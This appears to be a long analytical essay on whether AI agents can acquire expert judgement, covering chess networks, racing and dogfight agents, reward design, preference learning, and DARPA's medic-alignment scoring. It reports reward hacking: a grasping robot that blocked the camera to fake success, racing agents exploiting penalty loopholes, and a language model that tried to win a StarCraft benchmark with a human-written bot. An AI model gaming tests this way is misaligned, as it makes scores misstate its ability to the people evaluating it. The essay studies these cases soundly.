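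This is strong evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead, because changing its information about the future move changed the present one. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They also followed only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that it considers several lines, but the look-ahead varied greatly with the position.

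Other examples look more like recognition. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that found the only move to reach a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side can't break through, and correctly rated the position as a draw. This is hard to discover by looking ahead move by move, because the stronger side can keep making harmless moves for a long time. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, which human beginners learn early by following them one stone at a time.

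Any look-ahead inside the network also has limits. Miłosz and colleagues report that the Chessformer network finds 99.9% of forced mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58% of mates in five. This decline is consistent with both look-ahead and pattern recognition, because longer mates take more calculation and probably also form less familiar patterns.

The network can even find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move Leela's network would have chosen at each stage of its processing. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate stage, but a quieter, safer move replaced it by the end. Of these "forgotten" puzzles, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solved. The look-ahead still worked normally. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's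 internal numbers to weaken its bias towards safe moves, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The same thing can happen with very simple moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) describes a position in which White can give checkmate in one move. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a more cautious pawn capture 35.8%, apparently because it gave too much weight to defensive considerations around one pawn.

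The training objective doesn't explain these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues found that the search the network learns to imitate would put almost all its weight on the winning move. Despite this target and a huge amount of practice, the network still learned to play safe, which is usually sensible but occasionally makes it lose. Even a short search would catch a missed mate in one, but an agent with no time to search can't correct the mistake this way.

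### Teaching the machine's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers may be able to extract a network's skill after training, even if nobody specified it in advance. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be found in the network's internal numbers, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. This supports Kahneman and Klein's view that the cues behind a genuine skill can be specified in principle, at least where people already have names for them.

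Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the method. The team represented each concept as a pattern in the network's internal numbers that accounted for a plan of several moves, and kept each pattern as simple as possible. They discarded concepts that added nothing to what they could find in human games, as well as those that another network without the concept couldn't learn and use.

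They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on the kingside with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, the grandmasters found more of its moves than before.

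This is encouraging, but four people are a small sample, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that they just got used to this kind of puzzle. The grandmasters were also scored on their agreement with AlphaZero, which is sensible when AlphaZero is much the stronger player but doesn't show whether they went on to win more games.

The team taught the grandmasters through examples and relied on them to see the pattern, because it thought putting the concepts into words might take a new language. This matters for the dispute about tacit knowledge because Polanyi's apprentice learns from a master in much the same way. The study therefore shows that people can extract some machine skill and pass it on, but not that they can write it down as rules. The pupils were also unusually good, and a developer might struggle to teach the same concepts to a club player.

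### Drones and table tennis

Drone racing is closer than chess to the settings that interest Klein and his colleagues, because the agent has to work from imperfect sensors and can't stop to think. In chess, the pieces stay still while a player thinks, and both players can see the whole board. Human drone pilots race by remote control, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera.

In 2022, an autonomous drone called Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races, according to *MonoRace* (2026). *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions, Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper. Swift used only its onboard camera and motion sensors. Its policy learned in simulation, earning rewards for getting closer to the next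 gate and keeping it in view.

Swift's advantage came partly from faster reactions, which have little to do with judgement. It took about 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, whereas expert pilots take about 220. At 100 km/h, a drone travels five metres in the difference. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's. Swift took no account of its opponent, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. A race like this tests speed far more than the ability to read an adversary.

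In April 2025, autonomous drones raced in Abu Dhabi without outside help, each using only one forward-facing camera and motion sensors. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a course with gates 1.5 metres across in an area of 95 by 28 metres. The best autonomous drones then met the best human pilots in a knockout tournament, and MonoRace, one of the drones, won. But human pilots still win some races. In one described in *On Your Own* (2025), the human pilot finished in 5.04 seconds and the autonomous drone in 5.60.

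Table tennis depends much more on the opponent, because a good player varies the spin and tries to hide it. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes a DeepMind robot that played 29 people of different standards. It won 13 of the 29 matches, beating all the beginners but none of the advanced players. The players noticed that it struggled with underspin, and the researchers then found that it returned only half the balls with some underspin and almost none of those with a lot.

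Less than two years later, in spring 2026, a robot called Ace beat eight of the nine professionals it played, according to *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026). One of the eight was Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist at Tokyo and Paris who once ranked fifth in the world. At this level, the ball can travel at more than 20 metres a second and spin about 160 times a second, and it often reaches the opponent in less than a quarter of a second. A goalkeeper facing a penalty has about the same time between the taker planting the supporting foot and striking the ball.

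Ace's results are strong evidence that machines can cope with speed, physical skill and a skilled opponent at the same time, but they don't show how much of its success came from judgement. Its designers built a new robot because no industrial robot on the market had both the speed and the reach they needed. A player with a faster arm can wait longer to read the spin, just as a goalkeeper who could cross the goal in half the time could wait for better cues.

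### When the practice has to come from a simulator

Board games suit this kind of training unusually well. The rules are exact, so a program can work out what any move leads to. A game is also very easy to repeat, and the result is clear. An agent can therefore easily meet the sceptics' second condition, adequate practice with feedback.

Fires and battles offer none of this. The longest training run of AlphaGo Zero took 29 million games. If each fire lasted an hour, a commander would need about 3,300 years without a break to fight that many, and he would lose most of the early buildings while he learned.

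Machine-learning researchers reply that agents can practise in simulation. Their best example is Swift, which learned to fly in a simulator and then beat people on a physical track. Kaufmann and colleagues used recordings of real flights to correct errors in how the simulator modelled the drone's movement and sensor readings. A developer could similarly simulate thousands of burning buildings at once, start each fire under slightly different conditions, and let an agent learn which decisions save people.

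That is a good reply where people understand the physics. Engineers know the equations for a drone's motion well, and recorded flights can supply most of what is missing. Even so, *On Your Own* lists the transfer of skills from simulation to reality as an open research question. An agent learns whatever works in the simulator and can't tell what works only there.

An agent also can't learn a cue that the simulator doesn't contain. A simulated ward built from the medical literature would have lacked some of the signs that the neonatal nurses used, and an agent couldn't have discovered them there however long it practised. Records of real infants could have helped, but only if somebody had recorded those signs.

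This makes the field researchers' interviews useful even to a developer who trains agents on results. The developer has to make sure the simulator includes the cues that experts use, but doesn't have to state the rules that connect those cues to decisions. The commander at the plastics factory expected the smoke to turn white within a minute if the water was reaching the fire, so a useful fire simulator needs smoke that does this. The spongy roof is harder, because the simulator would have to reproduce how it feels underfoot.

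People are even harder to simulate. An agent that practises against copies of itself learns to counter the tricks those copies use. That is enough in chess, where the rules limit what an opponent can do, but a real attacker may do something that nobody put in the simulator.

Finally, somebody has to decide what the simulator will reward. A win, a draw or a loss was enough for AlphaZero, but a reward for fire commanders would also have to reflect how much risk to the crew is acceptable.

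## Can an objective express what experts care about?

If a reward for putting out fires ignores the risk to the crew, a designer can add a penalty for casualties, then another when the next fire reveals a new omission. Researchers who train agents tend to treat such gaps as ordinary mistakes that designers can correct as they find them. Someone who sides with Polanyi or the Dreyfus brothers would expect the corrections never to end, because experts can't list in advance everything they are trying to protect.

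Agents in motor racing and air combat became extremely good at the part of the job that a computer could measure, but they also did things that experts would not accept from a human.

### What Gran Turismo Sophy is rewarded for

Gran Turismo Sophy is an agent from Sony AI that races cars in the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport*. Good racers try to win but also follow a code of fair driving. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agent was trained to do both. Ten times a second, the agent chooses how far to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Its reward at each step is a weighted sum of the terms below, and the designers set the weights by hand for each track.

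| Term | What the agent gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Progress | Gains the distance it has advanced along the track, or nothing while it is off the course |
| Leaving the course | Loses the time spent off the course, multiplied by the square of its speed |
| Hitting a wall | Loses the time in contact, multiplied by the square of its speed |
| Tyre slip | Loses more the further the tyres slide away from where they point |
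| Passing | Gains the distance it makes up on each nearby car, and loses the distance that car makes up on it |
| Any collision | Loses a fixed amount for touching another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end collision | Loses the square of the difference in velocity when it hits a car in front |
| Unsporting collision | Loses a further fixed amount for contact that is probably its own fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight |

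The last term applied only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, where the designers also dropped the tyre-slip penalty and softened the one for leaving the course. The squared terms penalise serious offences much more heavily, so running into a car at 20 km/h above its speed carries four times the penalty of running into it at 10 km/h above.

Rewarding progress alone didn't teach the agent to race, because it could collect a large reward by following a fast opponent without risking a crash. The designers therefore added the passing term. But no term rewards finishing ahead, and the objective gives weight mostly to the next few seconds. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9896 and ten steps a second, a reward 30 seconds away counts for about 4% of the same reward now. This may explain a weakness that Wurman and colleagues noticed. The agent fights to pass a driver who is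 about to serve a penalty, whereas a strategic human might wait for him to slow down.

### Writing down fair driving

In these races, human judges called stewards decide whether a collision deserves a penalty. The rules are ambiguous, and stewards consider the context, including how the contact affected the cars. For each collision, the game gave the agent only a signal that contact had happened.

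Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to turn the stewards' judgement into numbers. The designers first penalised every collision, which made the agent brake cautiously around other cars. When they made the penalty very large, the agent avoided collisions by pulling off to the side, waiting for everyone to go past and then driving round alone.

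The designers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so they talked to stewards and wrote rules themselves. The agents found loopholes in every version. Just over a week before a public event against champions, the team tested its latest agents against some of the best racers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents shoved cars out of the way and blocked anyone who tried to pass. The feedback was that stewards at the real event would disqualify the agents.

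In the remaining week, the team settled on the combination in the table. A small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, and larger penalties for the clearest offences discouraged bad driving without making the agent timid.

Four copies of the agent then raced four leading Japanese players on 2 July 2021. The Gran Turismo website records that the agent had the best lap time in all three races and won two of them, but its team lost 86 points to 70 because every car's finishing position counted. Its cars received two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans received one penalty. In the rematch on 21 October, the agent's team won 104 to 52.

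The agent's win in the rematch is weak evidence that its designers had found a better way to express fair driving. The biggest change to the collision penalties came before the agent's earlier defeat. Wurman and colleagues report only small changes to the rewards after that defeat, along with a larger network, better training and a better mix of practice opponents.

Agents trained with the same reward caused many more collisions when they practised only against the game's built-in drivers. Agents that practised against accident-prone opponents seemed to learn that any nearby car was dangerous, and kept away. So even a good objective doesn't alone determine how an agent will behave. A designer who sees bad driving can't tell from the driving alone whether to change the penalties or the practice opponents.

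The reward didn't fully express what the experts wanted, so they also had to judge the trained policies themselves. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies, and automatic tests reduced these to a shortlist. A committee then used scores, plots and videos to pick the policies that seemed competitive and well behaved. Test drivers raced against the finalists, and their opinions counted towards the choice. The team also used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres at Sarthe, where the start was crowded.

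Still, the agent drove about as fairly as the champions. In the October race at Sarthe, the stewards gave its team two penalties for excessive contact and the humans one penalty and two warnings. Those numbers are small, but they suggest that a rough objective can be good enough if experts choose among the agents it produces. When Wurman and colleagues later removed parts of the collision penalties, test drivers and stewards found the resulting agents much too unsportsmanlike, so the written penalties did help make the agent drive fairly.

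### Head-on at the AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 the US military research agency DARPA held the finals of a contest in which agents flew simulated F-16s in close combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent from the small company Heron Systems beat those of seven other teams, then faced a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger. He flew in a virtual-reality headset and lost 5–0. The Center for Public Integrity reports that he never managed to fire a shot.

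Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built the runner-up at Lockheed Martin, explain how the simulator scored a fight. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000-d}{2500},$$

where $d$ is the distance in feet. At 2,500 feet this is 0.2, and at 1,000 feet it is 0.8. A pilot lost when his aircraft had taken too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet. The formula rewards getting close and aiming well, and it makes no difference whether the shot comes from behind or from in front.

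Heron's agent flew straight at its opponent while firing its gun, then turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity explains that human pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The distance prevents accidents, and it is also useful in combat because a pilot who blows up an aircraft right in front of him may suck the debris into his engine.

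The runner-up's design shows how much a policy's behavior can depend on one reward term. Pope and colleagues trained several policies, and another network chose among them ten times a second. One policy's reward drew on fighter pilots' advice about getting behind the opponent. Its main positional term gave about +1 for pointing at the opponent from directly behind and about −1 for pointing at it head-on. Two other policies had a term that considered only how well the aircraft was pointing at its target, so both positions received the maximum value, 0. Those two policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

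The pilots' advice was partly right about how to win. The policy built on it did better from neutral starting positions, while one of the others did better in head-to-head attacks. The finished agent used all three policies and beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0. Pope and colleagues had a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch recordings of the policies, then adjusted the rewards in response, much as Sony's test drivers helped correct the racing agent.

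The 5–0 score is weaker evidence of judgement than it looks. The agents received exact information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in a real fight, and a commentator quoted by Aviation Today (2020) called the winner's aim "superhuman". In The Next Web (2020), DARPA's programme manager acknowledged that the agent might have been exploiting a quirk of the simulation. Banger also fought much as F-16 pilots are trained to, against an agent that had no reason to fight that way. In the last round he used violent manoeuvres to survive the first few passes, which suggests that he was adapting, but he still lost.

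The head-on attacks are poor evidence that experts' concerns can't be put into words. The Air Force's training rules are written down, and a minimum distance is very easy to program. The objective left it out because the contest didn't require it. Deciding who caused a collision on a racetrack is a different problem, because the designers wanted a rule for it but couldn't find one that worked.

The pilots' rule may not suit every agent. It exists partly to keep pilots alive in training, and an air force might accept a greater risk of collision for a cheap aircraft with nobody in it. But people in the other aircraft or on the ground would still want the distance kept. A designer therefore has to know what a rule protects before deciding whether to copy it.

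### What changed in real aircraft

AI agents first fought a human pilot in real F-16s in September 2023. The AI flew the X-62A, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as a specially modified F-16. The program's agents had consistently beaten people in simulation, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that those simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft until it broke. The team added one before the flights. Johns Hopkins APL, which had run the 2020 contest, also built training rules and safety protocols into the software that connected the agents to the aircraft.

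The pilots and agents started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second from colliding. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. The commandant of the Test Pilot School told The Debrief that the agents had broken none of the training rules, which he said codify airmen's "safety and ethical norms".

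The team kept the nose-to-nose attacks that Heron's agent had used, rather than banning them, and made them safer, with at least 20 times the separation of the closest passes in the simulator. This supports the machine-learning researchers' view, because people noticed what was missing, wrote it down and got agents that complied.

However, the Air Force has classified the results of the fights, so outsiders can't tell how much the rules reduced the agents' performance. The flights also tested rules that pilots had already written. DARPA (2026) has since moved on to testing agents in modified standard F-16s, with a pilot on board to monitor them. The programme's manager said in July 2026 that many hard questions remained about how well such agents would perform, and how far people could trust them, in the confusion of modern warfare.

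### StarSkirmish: winning with someone else's bot

A StarCraft player has to run an economy and command an army in real time while an opponent tries to destroy both. In the benchmark StarSkirmish, a language model gets an hour to write a bot that plays the game for it, so the benchmark tests whether a model can put fast judgement into code when it has time to think.

In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model has an hour to build a bot from a skeleton that only gathers resources. It also gets the source code of three simple demonstration bots and two standard code libraries. During the hour, it can play practice games and read reports on them. It repeats this process to produce five bots in total. Each bot then plays 18 games against each of 13 opponents: ten competitive bots written by people and the three demonstration bots. A bot wins by destroying all its opponent's buildings,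 or by having destroyed more in total if the game reaches an hour. The model's score is its bots' average win rate.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first of nine models, but won only about 19 of its 270 games (7%) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. The programmers of those bots had much longer than an hour, so the result doesn't show that models can't write a bot as good. The best predictor of a model's score was how much it practised against the strongest opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker opponents.

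A model could do far better by submitting one of the strong bots. The human-written Stardust scored exactly 100 on the scale that McPheeters used for the first version of the benchmark. In early October, *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had tried to get ahead by taking a human-made bot. The number of wins is the same whoever wrote the code, but people who run or follow such a contest expect each entrant to submit its own work, because otherwise the score doesn't measure the entrant's ability.

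Once someone notices the problem, an organiser can easily write a rule against submitting other people's bots. It is harder to say how much borrowing is too much, because the benchmark gives every model code to learn from and build on. Copying one clever routine might be good engineering, while copying everything and renaming the variables would be cheating. Programmers could probably judge most cases in between, but might struggle to write a rule that covered them all.

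### Learning the objective from comparisons

Designers who can't write a rule can ask experts to choose between examples and train a network to predict their choices. Suppose a steward watches two short recordings of a car passing another, $a$ and $b$, and says which was better driving. A reward network gives each recording a number, $r(a)$ or $r(b)$, and predicts that the steward will prefer $a$ with probability

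$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

If a clean pass has a reward of 1.5 and a pass with a slight bump has 0.5, the network predicts that stewards will choose the clean pass 73% of the time. If they actually choose it 90% of the time, training widens the gap between the two rewards from 1 to about 2.2. The prediction depends only on this gap, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%.

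Chess ratings use the same curve with different units. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) used this curve to rate bots. A gap of 400 points in its ratings means odds of 10 to 1, which is equivalent to a gap of 2.3 in the formula above.

Once the network predicts the steward's choices well, the designer trains the agent to earn a high reward from it. The agent will soon drive in ways that the steward hasn't judged, so the designer collects new recordings, asks the steward for more comparisons and updates the network.

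Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this method well known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. This is strong evidence that an objective can capture something a designer would find hard to specify, since few people could write a formula for a good backflip. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because anyone can recognise a backflip and the robot had no opponent.

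The method has loopholes too. In the same project, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. A racing agent might similarly learn to bump other cars in ways that look accidental on a replay.

The formula also assumes that one number per recording can explain everyone's choices. If half the stewards strongly prefer bold driving and the other half strongly prefer caution, the network will give both styles the same reward, just as it would if none of the stewards cared. As with Goldberg's models of clinicians, the network will reproduce any mistake that all the experts share.

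Comparisons might have helped Sony's designers, because stewards could have judged whole incidents, including what happened after the contact, without anyone writing a rule for blame. The designers would still have needed a lot of the stewards' time, because collisions vary far more than backflips do and the agent would have kept finding new kinds.

### From comparisons to rubrics

A comparison shows which example an expert prefers, but not why. Designers of language models have recently turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet, each worth a number of points. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write such criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, and a language model checked each answer against them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubrics for training. Language models wrote the rubrics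 using reference answers, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. On HealthBench, the trained model did better than one trained on a single overall rating.

A steward could write a rubric for overtaking, with points for leaving the other driver room and a deduction for forcing him to brake. The grader could be slow, because it would score recordings during training, not during the race. The designer could also see which criterion an agent had failed, which is difficult with a single learned score.

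But someone or something still has to decide whether a driver left enough room. The collision penalties for Gran Turismo Sophy were a kind of rubric, limited to criteria that a computer could calculate from the cars' positions and speeds. A grader that watches the recording might apply vaguer criteria such as "enough room", provided it agrees with stewards on difficult cases. Success at grading medical answers doesn't show that it would, because grading written text doesn't require judging how cars move.

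### Slow ratings of fast decisions

Comparisons and rubrics both rely on experts judging recordings, usually with time to think and often knowing how things turned out. A driver deciding whether to go for a gap has neither the time nor that knowledge. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey found that people rated the same decision, such as a doctor's choice to operate, as better when it turned out well, even though the doctor had the same information beforehand in either case. Training an agent on such ratings would reward it for luck.

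Racing stewards legitimately consider how an incident ends, so hiding the ending from raters would remove relevant information. A small bump that sends a car into a wall is a worse offence than one that has no effect. Ratings would be closer to a steward's ruling if raters saw the ending, and closer to a driver's judgement in the moment if they didn't. A designer has to decide which of these the agent should learn.

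Slow ratings may also set a standard that no human driver could meet. A steward watching a replay can see that a gap was slightly too narrow, when a driver at full speed could only have guessed. This needn't be a problem for an agent like Gran Turismo Sophy, which received the exact positions and speeds of the cars around it. The greater danger is that experts with time to think will apply the official guidelines instead of the judgement they use in practice, as the judges in the Dreyfus brothers' example did when they knew they were in an experiment.

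A designer could run a simple experiment to test whether slow ratings match judgement in the moment. Experts would compare the same pairs of recordings twice, some weeks apart. One time, the recordings would play at full speed and stop at the moment of decision, and the experts would have two seconds to answer. The other time, they could watch everything as slowly as they liked. The experts should also repeat each version, because some answers would differ just from inconsistency. If their fast and slow answers differed no more than their repeated ones, slow ratings would be a fair substitute for judgement in the moment.

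### An experiment on the objective

We can't tell from the agents built so far whether a designer could eventually write down everything that matters, because their designers changed several things at once. A better test would train racing agents with the same network, practice opponents and amount of practice, vary only the reward, and avoid hand-picking the best-behaved policies. One agent would be rewarded only for its finishing position, and another would have hand-written reward terms like Gran Turismo Sophy's. Two more would learn their reward from stewards' comparisons of recordings, one using fast recordings without the ending and the other using slow recordings with it.

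All four agents would race champions on tracks that the designers had never used. New stewards would judge every incident without knowing which cars had human drivers. In July 2021, Gran Turismo Sophy's team received about two penalties in three races. By a rough calculation, it would take about 70 races per agent to detect a halving of that rate.

If the agent with hand-written terms won as many points as the others and drove as fairly as the champions, the machine-learning researchers would have a strong case that designers can write an adequate objective. If it drove less fairly than an agent trained on comparisons, the latter would have learned something from the stewards' choices that the designers failed to write down. The difference between the two agents trained on comparisons would show whether it matters how the stewards watched.

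The designers should then add a term to the objective for each kind of offence the stewards found, retrain the agent and repeat the races on new tracks. The machine-learning researchers would expect new kinds of offence to become rare after a few rounds. If the stewards kept finding new kinds at the same rate, no matter how many terms the designers added, the philosophers of tacit knowledge would be right about this skill.

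## Should agents be scored by agreement with experts or by results?

A race produces a finishing order and a list of stewards' penalties, so Sony's designers could score their agent by both results and expert judgment. A military medic's decisions are harder to score, because he may see only one mass-casualty incident in his career and nobody can tell afterwards how many people would have lived if he had treated them in a different order. DARPA has therefore been funding a way to score agents by how closely their decisions resemble those of particular medics.

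The choice matters because scoring agents by agreement with experts can rank them differently than scoring them by results. This happened with the video-game goalkeepers and with AlphaGo Zero, which beat a network that was better at predicting experts' moves.

### When results mislead

Results are a poor guide when the events that matter are rare. Suppose one air-defence agent mistakes an airliner for an attacker once in 1,000 contacts and another does so once in 2,000. An evaluator would need to watch each agent handle about 47,000 contacts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A clean record isn't very reassuring either, because an agent that errs 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of handling 100 contacts without a mistake.

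Luck also makes results unreliable, even when events are common. Suppose a poker agent wins an average of five chips per 100 hands, but its result over any 100 hands typically differs from that average by 90 chips. After 10,000 hands, it would still have a nearly 30% chance of being behind.

Evaluators can remove much of the luck from results if they can compute what usually follows from a decision. A chess engine can estimate how much a move reduced the player's chance of winning, whatever happened later in the game. A poker program can average over all the cards that might have come next. Both calculations rely on exact rules. For a fire or a battle, an evaluator would need a simulator good enough to show what would have happened if the commander had acted differently.

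### When experts mislead

Agreement is quicker to measure because the evaluator needs only the experts' answers. Unfortunately, experts often give different ones. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk. Their agreement with the agreed correct answers, on a version of kappa that is more lenient towards near misses, ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. An agent that copied the first of these clinicians perfectly would be nearly useless.

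Experts can disagree even when they use detailed marking criteria. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had pairs of experts in law and finance mark the same answers against written criteria, and their marks agreed with a kappa of only 0.59.

Experts may be wrong even when they agree, so agreement with them doesn't show that a recommendation is right. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* compared the model's recommendations for 101 patients with those of a hospital's tumour board. The model matched the board in 76% of cases, with a kappa of 0.61, while an independent specialist matched it in about 90%. Every patient received the board's chosen treatment, so where the model disagreed, nobody found out whether its recommendation would have worked better. The specialist may have matched the board more often than the model did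 because of better judgement, or just because the specialist and the board had the same training.

### In the Moment: measuring a medic's priorities

DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, concerns decisions on which trusted people disagree and no answer is clearly right. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that the idea for its evaluation method came from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so evaluators check whether a program's outline falls within the range of the experts' outlines. In the Moment evaluates decisions in much the same way.

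The programme first measures a medic's attributes, meaning tendencies in how he decides. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four:

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far the medic favours patients who weren't to blame for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | How far he favours patients from his own military unit |
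| Personal safety | How far he protects himself when there is danger |
| Search or stay | How far he favours looking for more casualties over treating the ones he has |

Medics reveal these attributes by answering mostly multiple-choice questions about described scenarios. A question about search or stay might describe a medic who hears, while bandaging a soldier after an explosion, that people may be hurt in the next building. Further questions could describe a worse wound or a more certain report. A medic who would leave even a badly wounded soldier to follow up a vague report is near the "search" end of the scale. DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), allowed no more than hundreds of questions in total.

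*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which describes an early set of triage questions, drew its attributes from earlier research and from interviews with triage experts. The interviews used cognitive task analysis, a group of methods that field researchers also use and that includes Klein's critical decision method. But the fireground interviews were mainly meant to find cues, while these attributes describe priorities.

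The software company Kitware builds agents that can take on a medic's profile. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model, guided by some worked examples, rates how strongly each available option expresses each attribute in the profile. A simple calculation then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's own scores. In the invented figures below, medic A scores 0.7 on search or stay and 0.4 on personal safety, and medic B scores 0.2 and 0.4.

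| Option | Search or stay | Personal safety | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish treating the soldier | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | **0.14** |
| Apply a tourniquet, then search with an escort | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.22** | 0.45 |
| Run to the next building at once | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

With A's profile, the agent applies a tourniquet and goes to search, but with B's it stays. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper on Kitware's method, calls a benchmark "steerable" if it measures whether a model can adopt any position along such scales.

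The profile can override medical need. In an example in *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. An agent without a profile treats the thief first, but one set to weigh moral merit heavily treats the other person first.

The alignment score measures how well an agent's attributes match those of the people it should resemble. DARPA's call suggested a scale from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment) and left the formula to the research teams. An agent compared with a group of trusted experts should score high if its attributes fall where many of theirs cluster. For one medic, a simple version would be 1 minus the average difference between the agent's attributes and his, regardless of whether the patients survive. If an agent scored 0.6 on search or stay and 0.5 on personal safety, its alignment with medic A would be 0.9.

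### What the trials found

DARPA wanted the alignment score to predict trust, which its programme manager defines as willingness to delegate a difficult decision (Turek, 2024, *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*). It also gave the evaluation to a separate company, CACI (DARPA, 2023), so that the companies building the agents wouldn't evaluate their own work.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant answered the attribute questions, then reviewed decisions by an agent set close to their own profile, an agent set far from it, and a baseline agent with no profile. Participants rated their trust in each agent and chose which one they would delegate to.

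The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for agents set on a single attribute and 0.23 for agents set on several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. DARPA had originally aimed for 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second, using a slightly different measure of correlation. The results were much more favourable when participants had to choose between the aligned agent and the baseline. They preferred the aligned agent 85% of the time, which is what DARPA had hoped for in the second phase.

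These results are compatible. Trust ratings vary partly because some people give every agent low marks. A choice between two agents removes that variation, and someone with only a slight preference for the aligned agent will still choose it every time. So the 85% shows that the preference was common, but it may not have been strong. Participants also couldn't answer "neither". *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advice on everyday dilemmas, let people turn down all the advisers, and it included some advisers that shared only the participant's decision and others that shared only the reasons. Medics might delegate to an agent because it makes the same decisions or because it reasons the same way, and this design could tell which.

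McVay and colleagues also put medics through a less constrained virtual-reality incident. The medics' attribute scores predicted choices such as whom they treated first and whom they evacuated, so the questions measure something about how medics act, at least in simulation.

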